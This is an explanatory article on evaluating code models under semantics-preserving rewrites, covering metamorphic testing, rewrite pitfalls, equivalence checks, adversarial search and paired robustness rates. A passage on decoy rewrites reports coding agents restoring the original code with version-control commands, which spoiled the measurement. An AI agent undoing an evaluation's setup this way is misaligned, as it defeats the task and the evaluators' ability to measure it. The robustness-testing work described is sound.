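# Measuring whether a code model's correct answers survive equivalent rewrites of the input

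## What it means for a correct answer to survive a rewrite

Code models are machine-learning models that read or write code, and most of them today are large language models. Evaluators usually give such a model each task once, in one form, and count the right answers. But programmers can write the same program in many ways, such as by using different variable names or reordering the conditions of an `if`, and a model that solves a task in one form may fail it in another. To measure how often this happens, evaluators give the model both forms and compare the results for each task.

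Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, give a small example. They asked a model called CodeGen-16B-mono to complete a Python function that removes the lowercase letters from a string. The prompt contained the function's name, a one-sentence description and three worked examples, such as `"PYTHon"` becoming `"PYTH"`. Then they changed the name from `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase` throughout the prompt and asked again. With the descriptions left out, the two completed functions look like this:

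```python
def remove_lowercase(str1):
    return "".join([i for i in str1 if i.isupper()])

def removeLowercase(str1):
    str2 = str1.lower()
    return str2
```

The first function turns `"PYTHon"` into `"PYTH"`. The second turns it into `"python"`, which is wrong, although the task had not changed at all.

The name change is a *semantics-preserving rewrite* ("rewrite" for short), which changes a program's text but not its relevant behaviour. The *original* is the input before the rewrite, and the *variant* is the input after it. An *item* is the smallest unit that the evaluator scores right or wrong, which here is one function. A *loss* is an item the model gets right on the original and wrong on the variant, and a *gain* is the reverse.

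### How evaluators score a code model

People use code models to write functions from descriptions. They also use them to repair faulty programs, predict what a program will return or print, sort programs into classes (such as malware or harmless), and write specifications, which are formal statements of what a program must do.

When a model predicts a class or a value, the evaluator can compare its output with an answer key. Generated programs are harder to check because many different programs do the same thing. So *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) ran each generated program against unit tests, small checks that feed the function an input and compare the result with the expected one. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The paper's benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7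 tests each. The paper also tried BLEU, a measure of textual similarity to a reference solution, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

*Point accuracy* is the share of items that a model answers correctly on one version of the inputs. For code generation it usually goes by the name pass@1, a special case of pass@*k*, which is the chance that at least one of *k* generated programs passes the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew *n* programs per problem (*n* at least as large as *k*), counted the number *c* that passed, and computed

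$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* programs picked from the *n* all fail. For *k* = 1 it equals (*n* − *c*)/*n*, so pass@1 is the average of *c*/*n* over the problems. If the model gives one answer per problem, that average is the share of problems solved. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on multilingual code generation, writes pass@1 in this form.

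When a model is sampled several times on the same problem, some of its answers can be right and others wrong. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single program from their 12-billion-parameter Codex model passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A correct answer to the second problem is lucky, and if the model then fails a rewritten version, the failure might be due only to chance in sampling.

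Unit tests can also accept wrong programs. The "correct" function above is arguably one of these, because it keeps only uppercase letters and so would delete the digit from `"PYTH3on"`, which was not part of the task. The worked examples contain only letters, so they don't expose the fault. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times more tests to HumanEval and fixed faulty reference solutions, which cut pass@1 by up to 19.3%. Lax tests are a particular problem when measuring survival, because some apparent losses will be cases where the program was wrong both before and after the rewrite, but the tests caught only the second one.

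### When two programs count as equivalent

Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same, but someone has to decide which behaviour counts. A program's behaviour includes the values it returns, the text it prints, the time it takes, the errors it raises and the names other code uses to call it. Even renaming `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase` would break any program that still used the old name, so the rename preserves behaviour only if the tests use the new name too.

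Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, require a rewritten program to behave the same as the original. Turning `x > 0` into `0 < x`, one of their illustrations, meets this requirement, but one of their eight rewrites inserts a print statement. In their opening example, code2seq, a model that predicts a method's name from its body, correctly names a Java method `indexOfTarget` but calls it `search` after they add logging lines. The method still returns the same value, but the program now prints extra output. This hardly matters for a model that names methods, but the same rewrite would change the right answer for a model that has to predict a program's printed output.

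A rewrite is equivalent if it preserves the behaviour that the task's score depends on, so an evaluator should write down that behaviour before making any variants.

In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) studies models that read a description of a circuit and write assertions, which state what the circuit must do under given conditions. One of the rewrites changes `a && b && c` to `c && b && a`. Aditi explicitly limits the claim of equivalence to Boolean behaviour, treating every signal as true or false and leaving out the "unknown" and "high-impedance" values that real SystemVerilog signals can also take. The same reordering is riskier in ordinary software. Python stops evaluating an `and` at the first false condition, so moving a check for a missing object after the code that uses the object can cause a crash.

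Equivalence is even harder to check for descriptions in English, because nobody can run them. Wang and colleagues rewrote code, paraphrased task descriptions and added typos to them, then had human annotators check the results. The annotators judged that over 90% of the altered prompts kept their meaning. That is a good rate, but when a model fails on one of the others, the prompt may be at fault.

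### Metamorphic testing

These comparisons use *metamorphic testing*, a software testing method older than language models. For many programs, testers have no *oracle*, which is a way to tell whether an output is right, or have only one that takes a lot of work to use. Metamorphic testing instead checks a relation between the outputs on related inputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the method to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and illustrates it with squaring. A tester may not know the square of some long decimal, but does know that the number and its negative must have the same square.

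Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a function *f* over two or more inputs and their outputs, written

$$R(x_1, \ldots, x_n, f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n)).$$

The tester starts from one or more source inputs, transforms them into follow-up inputs, runs the system on all of them and checks whether *R* holds. For rewrites of code, the source input is the original and the follow-up input is the variant. Their example is a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should get the same label, so *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂). If the labels differ, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which. If they agree, the tester learns much less, because a system that labels every sentence positive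 would also satisfy this relation.

The relation can also raise false alarms. Terragni describes a study that ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 relations for natural-language tasks. The models violated the relations 18% of the time on average, but when the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In the others, a paraphrase had changed the meaning, or two different outputs were both acceptable. Terragni expects fewer false alarms with code, because compiling and passing tests are yes-or-no outcomes.

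Evaluations of code models use the idea in a slightly unusual way, because a benchmark normally already has an oracle in its tests or reference answers. The relation lets the evaluator reuse that oracle. If a variant is equivalent to the original input, the same tests or answers can score it, perhaps after some translation of names, so one set can serve any number of variants.

### Same output or still correct

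An evaluator could check whether the model's output on the variant is the *same* as its output on the original, or whether it is *still correct*.

Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, chose sameness. They too studied models that predict the name of a Java method from its body. In their leading example, renaming one parameter from `other` to `var0` changes the prediction of a model called code2vec from `compareTo` to `getCount`. Their main measure is the percentage of variants on which the prediction changes in any way. They also published a breakdown by correctness, and it shows how much that percentage mixes together. These are their figures for code2vec under variable renaming, on the largest of their three datasets:

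| Prediction on the original | Prediction on the variant | Share of variants |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 15.40% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.25% |
| Wrong | Right | 1.40% |
| Wrong | The same wrong name | 42.55% |
| Wrong | A different wrong name | 37.40% |

The prediction changed on about 42% of the variants, but nearly nine tenths of those changes were from one wrong name to another. Almost three quarters of the stable predictions were wrong both times. Only the first two rows show whether correct answers survive, and there the model lost about 17% of the answers it had right.

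When a task has one right answer, then, requiring the same output after a rewrite is reasonable, but it is a poor substitute for checking correctness. For generation, the requirement isn't even reasonable. If the evaluator renames a variable in a half-written function, the model should use the new name in the rest, so a good completion will differ from the earlier one. Two completions can also reach the same result in entirely different ways. Wang and colleagues therefore judge each output by running its tests. Aditi translates the renamed identifiers in each assertion back to the old ones, then checks whether the assertion's condition is logically equivalent to the reference.

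*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, measures invariance only for classification, question answering and information retrieval, because it is hard to specify how a long free-text reference answer should change when the input is rewritten. For code, executable tests largely remove that difficulty.

The same benchmark pairs invariance with *equivariance*, which is whether the output changes when the meaning of the input does. For example, a model asked to remove uppercase letters instead of lowercase ones should write a different program. Equivalent rewrites cannot test this because they preserve meaning, so a model can have a high survival rate and still ignore parts of its input that matter on other tasks.

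### From changed predictions to paired rates

The first results in this field are dated because they concern small networks trained for a single task. Rabin and colleagues tested code2vec, code2seq and a graph-based network, GGNN, on about 2.8 million variants made with six kinds of rewrite. Predictions changed in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the rewrite. They also computed the share of originally correct predictions that became wrong, which averaged 23% for code2vec, 20% for code2seq and under 5% for GGNN. GGNN's share was low even though its predictions as a whole were far from stable, with about a third changing under variable renaming.

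Ramakrishnan and colleagues treated rewriting as an attack and searched for the variants that would lower a model's score most. On one Java dataset, a standard network's F1 score, which measures how well the parts of a predicted name match the true ones, fell from 37.8 to 23.3. Giving a local variable a random new name lowered the network's score by 0.3 points, while a name chosen to do damage lowered it by 2.2. These drops don't measure how many correct answers became wrong, because each is the difference between two overall scores.

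Wang and colleagues brought the question to code generation in 2022 with ReCode. They applied over 30 kinds of rewrite to HumanEval and to MBPP, another collection of short Python problems, and gave a model credit for a problem only if it solved every variant made with a given rewrite. The models they tested, such as CodeGen and InCoder, are long out of date. By 2025 the literature was large enough for a systematic review, *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, which surveys it by rewrite, task, model, programming language, dataset and metric.

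Aditi's 2026 study focuses on paired counts. It covers 40 circuit descriptions, which call for 295 assertions, and two small open models. One of them, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, wrote 159 correct assertions from the originals (53.9%) and 188 (63.7%) after Aditi replaced the identifiers with neutral names such as `id_000`. Although accuracy rose, 31 of the 159 assertions that the model originally had right went wrong (19.5%), while 60 others became correct. With so few programs, these estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the share lost runs from 8.8% to 30.6%, and the interval for the rise in accuracy includes zero. Even with a larger sample, the two accuracies alone would not show how many correct answers survived the renaming, because totals of 159 and 188 out of 295 are compatible with any number of losses from 0 to 107.

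## Making equivalent rewrites and checking that they are equivalent

Losing a correct answer on a variant counts against a model only if the variant is the same task as the original, and published rewrites often fail this condition. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 supposedly semantics-preserving rewrites from 28 publications. They reused 39, from four publications that had shared their code, and read up to 20 rewritten functions for each rewrite. Of these 39 rewrites, 23 changed what the code did. An evaluator who trusted all 39 would probably have blamed models for some wrong answers that these changes caused.

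### The main families of rewrite

The examples below are in Python, except for the last, which is a task description.

| Family | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `total = price * qty` | `amount = price * qty` |
| Operand reordering | `if a < b:` | `if b > a:` |
| Redundant syntax | `if ready:` | `if not not (ready):` |
| Control flow | `x = f() if ok else g()` | `x = g() if not (ok) else f()` |
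| Dead code | `return total` | `if False: unused = 0`, then `return total` |
| Reordered definitions | `def load(): ...`, then `def save(): ...` | `def save(): ...`, then `def load(): ...` |
| Paraphrase | "Remove the lowercase letters from a string." | "Given a string, delete every lowercase letter." |

Renaming variables is the most common rewrite, used in 25 of the 28 publications collected by Hort and colleagues, while 12 add dead code and only three swap operands. A rename can break code that still uses the old name, or clash with a name that already has a meaning. For example, changing a variable from `m` to `max` breaks a Python function that also calls the built-in `max`. Renaming can also break programs that look up their own variables by name, for instance through Python's `locals()`.

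These dangers grow with the size of the codebase. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) rewrites whole repositories to test coding agents, which are language models that search a codebase, edit files and run commands over many steps. Its renaming rule changes only local variables, and it skips any that the code passes as an argument, uses as a loop variable, sets from a function call or assigns more than once. These limits make the rule fairly safe, but the variables it does rename are unlikely to be the ones whose names matter most to a reader.

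*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the danger by leaving the names in the repository unchanged. Its tool, SchrodingerRepo, translates names as the agent reads the code, so that `QuerySet` appears as `LedgerSuite`, and translates them back before running the agent's commands. The tool does not translate the names of Python's built-ins and outside libraries, because an agent could not use them under invented names.

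Whether operands can be swapped safely depends on their types. Swapping the operands of `+` is harmless for two integers, but `"ab" + "cd"` and `"cd" + "ab"` are different strings, and a Python class can define `+` to do anything. Mahmud and colleagues therefore run a type-inference tool on both operands and skip the swap unless the tool can determine both types. The order of evaluation can matter too. `next(lines) < next(lines)` reads two lines and tests whether the first is smaller. Swapping the operands and reversing the comparison sign gives `next(lines) > next(lines)`, which still reads the lines in the same order but tests whether the first is larger.

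Redundant syntax is safe only in some positions. In an `if` condition, `not not (ready)` changes nothing, because the condition depends only on whether the value counts as true. But `return not not (name)` would make the function return `True` instead of the name. Python accepts `"time" + "out"` in place of `"timeout"` in most expressions, but not as a pattern in a `match` statement.

Control-flow changes have well-known pitfalls. When a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop, the programmer usually advances the counter on the last line of the body. A `continue` statement skips that line, so the loop may never end. Swapping the branches of an `if` requires negating its condition, and `a >= b` isn't always the negation of `a < b`. If either value is NaN, the floating-point value for an undefined result, both comparisons are false, so the safe negation is `not (a < b)`. Splitting `if A and B` into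 two nested `if` statements requires copying any `else` clause onto both levels, or nothing will happen when `A` is true and `B` is false.

Dead code looks like the safest family, since it never runs. But consider this function:

```python
count = 5

def report():
    if False: count = 0
    return count
```

`report()` returns 5 without the `if False` line but raises an error with it, because Python treats a name assigned anywhere in a function as local to that function, even if the assignment never runs. Adding an unused method to a class can also change behaviour, since some classes inspect their own contents. Mahmud and colleagues skip several kinds of class for this reason, including enumerations and classes with a custom metaclass (code that controls how Python builds the class).

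Reordering the definitions in a Python file is usually harmless, because a function can call another that is defined further down. But Python evaluates some parts of a definition as soon as it reaches them, including default argument values, decorators and parent classes, so `A` must be defined before `class B(A)`. SchrodingerRepo records these dependencies as a graph and picks a random order that satisfies all of them.

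SchrodingerRepo uses one language model to paraphrase a task description and another to look for lost requirements, and then an engineer reads the result. Mathematical formulas are easier to check than prose because we can use algebra to determine whether two of them are equivalent. *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Sarker, Downing and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only the formulas and leaves the English unchanged. One of its tasks asks for numbers *x* that are the *b*-th power of a natural number *a*. When *x* = *a*ᵇ was replaced with *x* + *b* = *a*ᵇ + *b*, GPT-4o wrote a program that incorrectly set *x* to *a*ᵇ + *b*. Some algebraic steps don't preserve equivalence, though. Multiplying both sides of an equation by zero gives a true statement that no longer constrains *x*.

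### Two rewrites that look safe

The first trap is a swap that defeats *short-circuit evaluation*, the rule that makes Python stop an `and` at the first false condition. This loop looks for a value in a list:

```python
# original
while i < len(xs) and xs[i] != target:
    i += 1

# operands swapped
while xs[i] != target and i < len(xs):
    i += 1
```

Suppose `xs` is `[4, 7]`, `target` is 9 and `i` starts at 0. Both loops move past 4 and 7, which makes `i` equal to 2. The original loop then checks `i < len(xs)`, which is false, so it ends without evaluating `xs[2]`. The swapped loop evaluates `xs[2]` first, and the program crashes because that element doesn't exist.

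If `target` is 7 instead, both loops stop at `i` = 1. A test suite that only searches for values in the list would therefore accept the rewrite.

Commercial tools make mistakes of this kind. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in IntelliJ IDEA, a popular Java editor. The original program reads `x[0]` only if a condition `c` is true. The editor's "extract method" command moved the `if` statement into a new method and passed `x[0]` to it as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it enters a method, so the new program reads `x[0]` even when `c` is false, and crashes if the array is empty. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers could not understand the problem from the first bug report.

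Floating-point sums are the other trap. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately and round after every addition, so the grouping of a sum can change its result:

```python
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3      # 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)      # 0.6
(1e16 + -1e16) + 1     # 1.0
1e16 + (-1e16 + 1)     # 0.0
```

The last two lines differ because floating-point numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so adding 1 to −10¹⁶ has no effect after rounding.

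Swapping the two operands of a single addition is safe for ordinary floating-point numbers, since `a + b` and `b + a` round the same way. But Python evaluates `a + b + c` as `(a + b) + c`, so reordering it to `c + b + a` also changes the grouping, which can change the result. For example, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives `0.6000000000000001`, while `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives `0.6`.

Whether a tiny numerical difference matters depends on the task. If a model has to predict the exact printed output, the difference changes the right answer. If a test accepts any result within a small tolerance, the difference usually doesn't matter, although a program that checks `total == 0.6` could take a different branch and produce a very different result. An evaluator who allows a tolerance should set it before looking at the results, because a loose one will also accept some wrong answers.

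### Ways to check a rewrite

Mahmud and colleagues call a rewrite semantics-preserving if, on every input, the original and rewritten programs return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same external effects, and either both halt or both run forever. No procedure can decide this for arbitrary programs, so evaluators rely on several partial checks.

The easiest way to keep rewrites equivalent is to apply each rule only where it is safe and skip any site where there is doubt. Most of the conditions in the catalogue above work this way. However, it's hard to think of every condition in advance. Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 faulty refactorings from three major Java editors, whose developers had good reason to get their rules right. In 185 cases the new program did not compile, which an evaluator would notice immediately. In the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently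 from the original.

Restricting where rewrites can apply also affects what the evaluator measures. For example, a program without a `switch` statement has none to convert. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) applied 18 rewrites to 700 Java programs to build part of the FormalBench benchmark. This produced 6,219 variants, or about nine per program. A plain average over variants would give more weight to programs with more places to rewrite, so they adjust their metrics for the number of rewrites that apply.

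*Differential testing* runs the original and the variant on the same inputs and compares the results. One difference proves that the programs are not equivalent, but any number of matches leaves open that some untried input would separate them. For random inputs, the risk is easy to calculate. If a rewrite changes the behaviour on a share *p* of inputs, then *n* independent random inputs will all miss the change with probability

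$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a rewrite changes a program's behavior on 1% of inputs, testing 100 random inputs will miss the change 37% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 300 inputs. This assumes that the random inputs resemble the ones that matter. Thousands of tests on long lists could easily miss a crash that only happens on an empty list.

For whole repositories, evaluators normally use the project's own tests. Mahmud and colleagues did this for their 14 rewrites, which are:

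- swapping `if` and `else` branches
- rewriting `for` loops with an explicit iterator
- splitting `and` conditions
- swapping the sides of comparisons
- unrolling one pass of a `while` loop
- adding double negations
- swapping commutative operands
- renaming local variables
- wrapping a block in a condition that is always true
- wrapping a block in a redundant `try`
- inserting an unreachable block
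- inserting an unused string
- inserting an unused method
- splitting string literals

Each rewrite was tested separately by applying it at every site in the project that met its conditions, running the full test suite, and comparing each test's outcome with its outcome on the original code. The projects were SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library (12,994 tests); sqlfluff, which checks the style of database queries (10,060 tests); and xarray, which handles labelled arrays of data (19,917 tests). No rewrite changed the outcome of any test.

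This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. Rewriting every eligible site is a stricter test than the experiment, which rewrites only some of them, and testing the rewrites separately would have shown which one caused a failure. But it isn't proof, as Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge, because the tests can only detect changes in behaviour that they exercise. FormalBench gives an idea of how much tests can miss. It started with 966 generated Java programs, of which 824 passed all the tests that came with them. After inspecting those programs and adding harder inputs, FormalBench kept only 700.

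Mahmud and colleagues also did not rerun the tests on the finished variants, each of which combines three kinds of rewrite. They argue that a chain of equivalent rewrites must end in an equivalent program. This is true if every rewrite is safe on every program, including programs that another rewrite has already altered, but they tested the rewrites only on unaltered code from three projects. The experiment also used other projects, such as Ansible and qutebrowser. Running the tests on every variant before an agent sees it would address much of this weakness, and should take little compute compared with running the agent.

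Formal methods can go beyond testing, but usually for a restricted kind of program. A truth table is the simplest case. If an expression has *n* true-or-false inputs, it has only 2ⁿ possible cases, so a computer can compare two expressions on all of them, at least when *n* is small. This suits circuit logic, which is why Aditi could reorder conditions there. It would wrongly approve the swapped loop above, however, because an ordinary truth table has no entry for a crash. These are the cases that can actually occur in that loop:

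| `i < len(xs)` | `xs[i] != target` | Bounds check first | Array access first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | False |
| False | Crash | False | Crash |

Deductive verifiers can also analyze loops and numbers. They turn a program and its specification into logical statements and try to prove them. FormalBench uses one to score the specifications that models write. An evaluator could use one to check whether an original and its variant both satisfy the same detailed specification. However, someone has to write that specification, and the verifier often returns "unknown", mostly because a specification lacks detail.

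People reading the variants can find faults that nobody thought to test for, as Hort and colleagues did. Reading is slow, so reviewers normally look at a sample from each kind of rewrite. If they look at 20 variants and find no fault, the true fault rate could still be well above 10%. A review of that size will usually miss a fault that occurs at one site in 50.

Language models could do some of the reading. GPT-5.4 identified 93.8% of the 226 faulty refactorings that Gheyi and colleagues collected, and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, identified 80.5%. But all 226 cases are faulty, so a model that labeled every rewrite faulty would have scored 100%. The programs are also short, at 28 lines or fewer. Letting the model under test decide which variants are valid would be unwise, since it may misread the same code both when checking the variant and when being tested on it.

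### When the original contains a bug

In a repair task, the model has to fix a buggy program, so the rewrite must preserve the bug. If the rewrite fixes the bug, the model has nothing left to do. If it adds a second bug, the model may fail because of that bug rather than because the code looks different.

Repair benchmarks usually come with two sets of tests. The first set passes before the repair and must keep passing, and the second fails until someone fixes the bug. SchrodingerRepo runs both sets on every variant whose code it has reordered or rewritten, and keeps the variant only if all the tests in the first set still pass and those in the second still fail.

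How the tests fail also matters. A test that failed on the original code because a function returned 3 instead of 4 might fail on the variant because the rewrite misspelled a name, and a pass-or-fail record would not show the difference. An evaluator can catch this by comparing the error messages, or by adapting the known fix to the variant and checking that all the tests then pass. The second check also confirms that the variant is solvable.

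The tests should stay the same. Mahmud and colleagues exclude test files from rewriting so that success means the same thing for the original and the variant. As a result, they can't rename anything the tests call by name, unless they translate names as SchrodingerRepo does.

### Natural rewrites and missing information

A variant can be equivalent to the original code and still look unlike anything a programmer would write. Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, argue that failures on such code are weak evidence of how a repair model would perform in practice. One of their examples renames a parameter from `val1` to `b5saeqw1`.

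Researchers first interviewed four senior developers to work out what "natural" should mean. This was necessary because three of the four were unsure. Ten developers then judged over a thousand rewrites of real Java bugs, made with 18 rules from earlier research. They considered 58.8% of the rewrites natural and 19.3% unnatural, with the rest in between. They judged rewrites of whole statements unnatural most often, at 62.4%.

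Natural rewrites accounted for 52.4% of the inputs on which a repair model's behaviour changed. If both percentages describe the same set of rewrites, natural rewrites caused changes about three quarters as often as unnatural ones. Dropping the unnatural rewrites would therefore reduce the measured fragility but not remove it. Whether to drop them matters more for comparisons between models, because Le-Cong and colleagues found that including them considerably changed the models' relative robustness.

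Judging naturalness by hand takes a lot of work, so they also tried to automate it. Their metric uses a language model to measure how predictable the code is before and after the rewrite, and a large relative loss of predictability counts as a sign of unnaturalness. It reached an AUC of 0.7, meaning that it correctly ranks a random pair of one natural and one unnatural rewrite about 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). That might be good enough to decide which rewrites a person should look at first. Using it to filter a benchmark seems riskier, because code that is predictable to one language model is probably easier for others too, so the filter might remove exactly the variants that make models fail.

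Unnatural code is sometimes what the evaluator wants, as in malware detection, where attackers can be expected to write strange code. But the evaluator should still check whether the rewrite has removed information that a human would use. A reader can tell what a function does from the name `remove_lowercase` but not from `id_000`. Replacing the first name with the second doesn't change how the program runs, but a programmer would work more slowly and might make mistakes. A model that fails after this rename has lost a clue that a competent programmer would also have used, so its failure is different from one caused by changing `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase`, which keeps the clue.

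A new name can even mislead, as when `QuerySet`, which suggests databases, becomes `LedgerSuite`, which suggests accounting. The human reviewers of SchrodingerRepo inspected 100 random instances for each kind of change and confirmed that the variants contained equivalent information for solving the issue. This check is useful and few evaluations have anything like it, but reviewers who compare both versions side by side know what `LedgerSuite` stands for, which the agent doesn't. A stricter check would give some programmers the originals and others the variants, and test whether both groups do equally well.

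Two of Mahmud and colleagues' 14 rewrites deliberately add misleading information. They take words from the issue description and put them in unused strings and methods, so that an agent searching for those words finds decoys. When a repository contained too many decoys, agents often noticed and restored the old code with version-control commands, which ruined the measurement, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys. Anyone who tests agents on rewritten repositories should check whether the agents restored the old code, or hide the version history from them.

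### Random and searched rewrites

A single function can have thousands of variants, and an evaluator can only run a few of them. The usual choice is between drawing variants at random and searching for the ones that do most damage. Suppose that *q*(*v*) is the probability that a model answers variant *v* correctly. Random sampling estimates the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim D}[q(v)],$$

where *D* is the distribution that the sampler draws from. A search tries to find the minimum

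$$\min_{v \in V} q(v)$$

over the set *V* of allowed variants. The average suits a team that wants to know how a model will cope with code in whatever style it happens to meet. The minimum suits a setting in which an opponent chooses the rewrite.

Mahmud and colleagues draw 20 random variants per task. For each variant, they pick three of their 14 rewrites and apply each to a random share of the repository's files. They always include the files that the correct fix would change, because otherwise many variants would differ from the original only in code the agent never opens. Within each chosen file, they rewrite 70% of the eligible sites. The rewrites target a median of about 7% of source lines on one benchmark and 8% on the other.

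They describe their results as lower bounds on the damage that equivalent rewrites can do, because the sampler gets no feedback from the agent and an opponent with feedback could do at least as much damage. This is right for the worst case. But ordinary differences in coding style could do less damage than the results show, since the sampler includes decoys and other code that few people would write. The average also depends on the sampler's settings. When the sampler applies three rewrites at a time, for example, the average can't show which of them caused a failure.

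Sarker and colleagues show how much the selection method matters. They gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, tasks that required some mathematical reasoning, and rewrote the formulas one to five times in a row. Their score is the share of variants for which the model's program matched a reference solution.

| How they chose each rewrite | Share correct |
|---|---|
| At random, allowing steps that undo earlier ones | 36.13% |
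| At random, without such steps | 30.17% |
| At random, favouring rewrites that had done more damage in a trial run | 17.54% |
| Only from the more damaging half | 14.64% |

The share correct varies by more than a factor of two across the rows, although the model and the kinds of rewrite are the same in each. Even the two purely random methods differ by six points, because random rewrites can cancel each other out, as when a method adds 3 to both sides and then subtracts it.

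A search can also use the model's internals. Ramakrishnan and colleagues inserted new names and strings into programs, choosing them either at random or with the network's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect its error. For most rewrites, the gradient-based choice lowered the F1 score 2 to 15 times as much as the random one. Wrapping a method in a `try` block lowered one network's score by 2.5 points with a random name for the caught exception and by 9.4 points with a name chosen using gradients.

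Searched variants are hard to use for comparing models because the search adapts to the model it attacks. Variants that sharply lower one model's accuracy may barely affect another's. If the evaluator runs a separate search for each model, the results depend partly on how well each search went, and a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. Random variants avoid these problems because every model can receive the same ones.

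The label "random" can be misleading, though. In the main experiment of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the "random" attack chose names at random but tried all eight kinds of rewrite on each program and kept the one that caused the largest error. It lowered their standard network's F1 score from 37.8 to 29.5, a drop of 8.3 points. No single kind of rewrite with random names lowered that score by more than 4.0 points, so at least half of the drop came from picking the worst of the eight for each program.

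## Computing conditional robustness, invariance failure and flip rate

All of these rates come from one small table. The evaluator scores each item twice, once on the original and once on the variant, and counts how many items fall into each of four cells. These are the counts for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite when Aditi renamed the identifiers in 40 circuit descriptions:

| | Right on the variant | Wrong on the variant | Total |
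|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | *R* = 128 | *L* = 31 | *B* = 159 |
| Wrong on the original | *G* = 60 | 76 | 136 |
| Total | *T* = 188 | 107 | *N* = 295 |

*N* is the number of items, *B* the number right before the rewrite, *T* the number right after it, and *R* the number right both times. *L* and *G* are the losses and gains, so *B* = *R* + *L* and *T* = *R* + *G*. The rates follow directly:

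| Rate | Formula | DeepSeek under renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy change | (*G* − *L*)/*N* | 29/295 = +9.8 points |
| Conditional robustness (CR) | *R*/*B* | 128/159 = 80.5% |
| Invariance failure (IF) | *L*/*B* = 1 − CR | 31/159 = 19.5% |
| Any-flip rate | (*L* + *G*)/*N* | 91/295 = 30.8% |

The accuracy change is gains minus losses, so the two can cancel, while the any-flip rate is their sum. CR and IF use only the top row of the first table, so gains don't affect them.

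In Python, with two lists of `True` and `False` verdicts, the calculation is:

```python
def paired_rates(before, after):
    N, B = len(before), sum(before)
    L = sum(b and not a for b, a in zip(before, after))
    G = sum(a and not b for b, a in zip(before, after))
    return {
        "accuracy change": (G - L) / N,
        "CR": (B - L) / B if B else None,
        "IF": L / B if B else None,
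        "any-flip": (L + G) / N,
    }
```

Both lists must cover the same items in the same order. If the model returns nothing for a variant, perhaps because it reached its output limit, the item should stay in the list and be marked wrong. Dropping it would remove a loss from the count and make the model look more stable than it is.

Evaluators sometimes can't match the items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared language models with compressed copies, which store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. For some pairs in the public record, the evaluators had run the two models on entirely different items, so nobody could pair the results, and a reader couldn't have known this from the two accuracies alone.

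### How Aditi scored the assertions

Aditi's items are smaller than programs. Take this fragment of a circuit description:

```systemverilog
if (reset)
  q = 0;
else if (load)
  q = d;
```

It contains two assignments, so it gives two items, which Aditi calls assignment behaviours, and the model has to write an assertion for each. The second assignment happens only when `reset` is false and `load` is true, so its assertion should require `q` to equal `d` whenever `!reset && load` holds. An assertion that checked only `load` would be wrong, because it would also require `q = d` during a reset.

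The circuits come from VERT, a public dataset of 20,000 circuit descriptions with reference assertions. Aditi kept the 10,400 built from nested `if` statements or longer `if`/`else` chains, and excluded those built from `case` statements because they often depended on "unknown" signal values and some of their reference assertions were malformed. Aditi then removed 1,243 records that had duplicate assertion names or an unexpected number of assertions, since these could not be matched one to one with the assignments. From the remaining 9,157, Aditi chose 40 programs with different structures. Half use nested `if` statements and half use `if`/`else` chains. Half of each group are synchronous, meaning a clock signal controls the timing. The 40 programs contain 295 assignments, or about seven each.

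The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, both compressed to 4-bit precision to run on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory. Both received the same instructions for every original and variant and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Neither model is close to the best models of 2026, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to what current models do.

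Aditi created up to three variants of each program: one with its conditions reordered, one with neutral names, and one with redundant parentheses, so that a condition like `a && b` becomes `((a) && (b))`. Two programs had no conditions that could be safely reordered, so the reordered set has 38 programs and 280 items.

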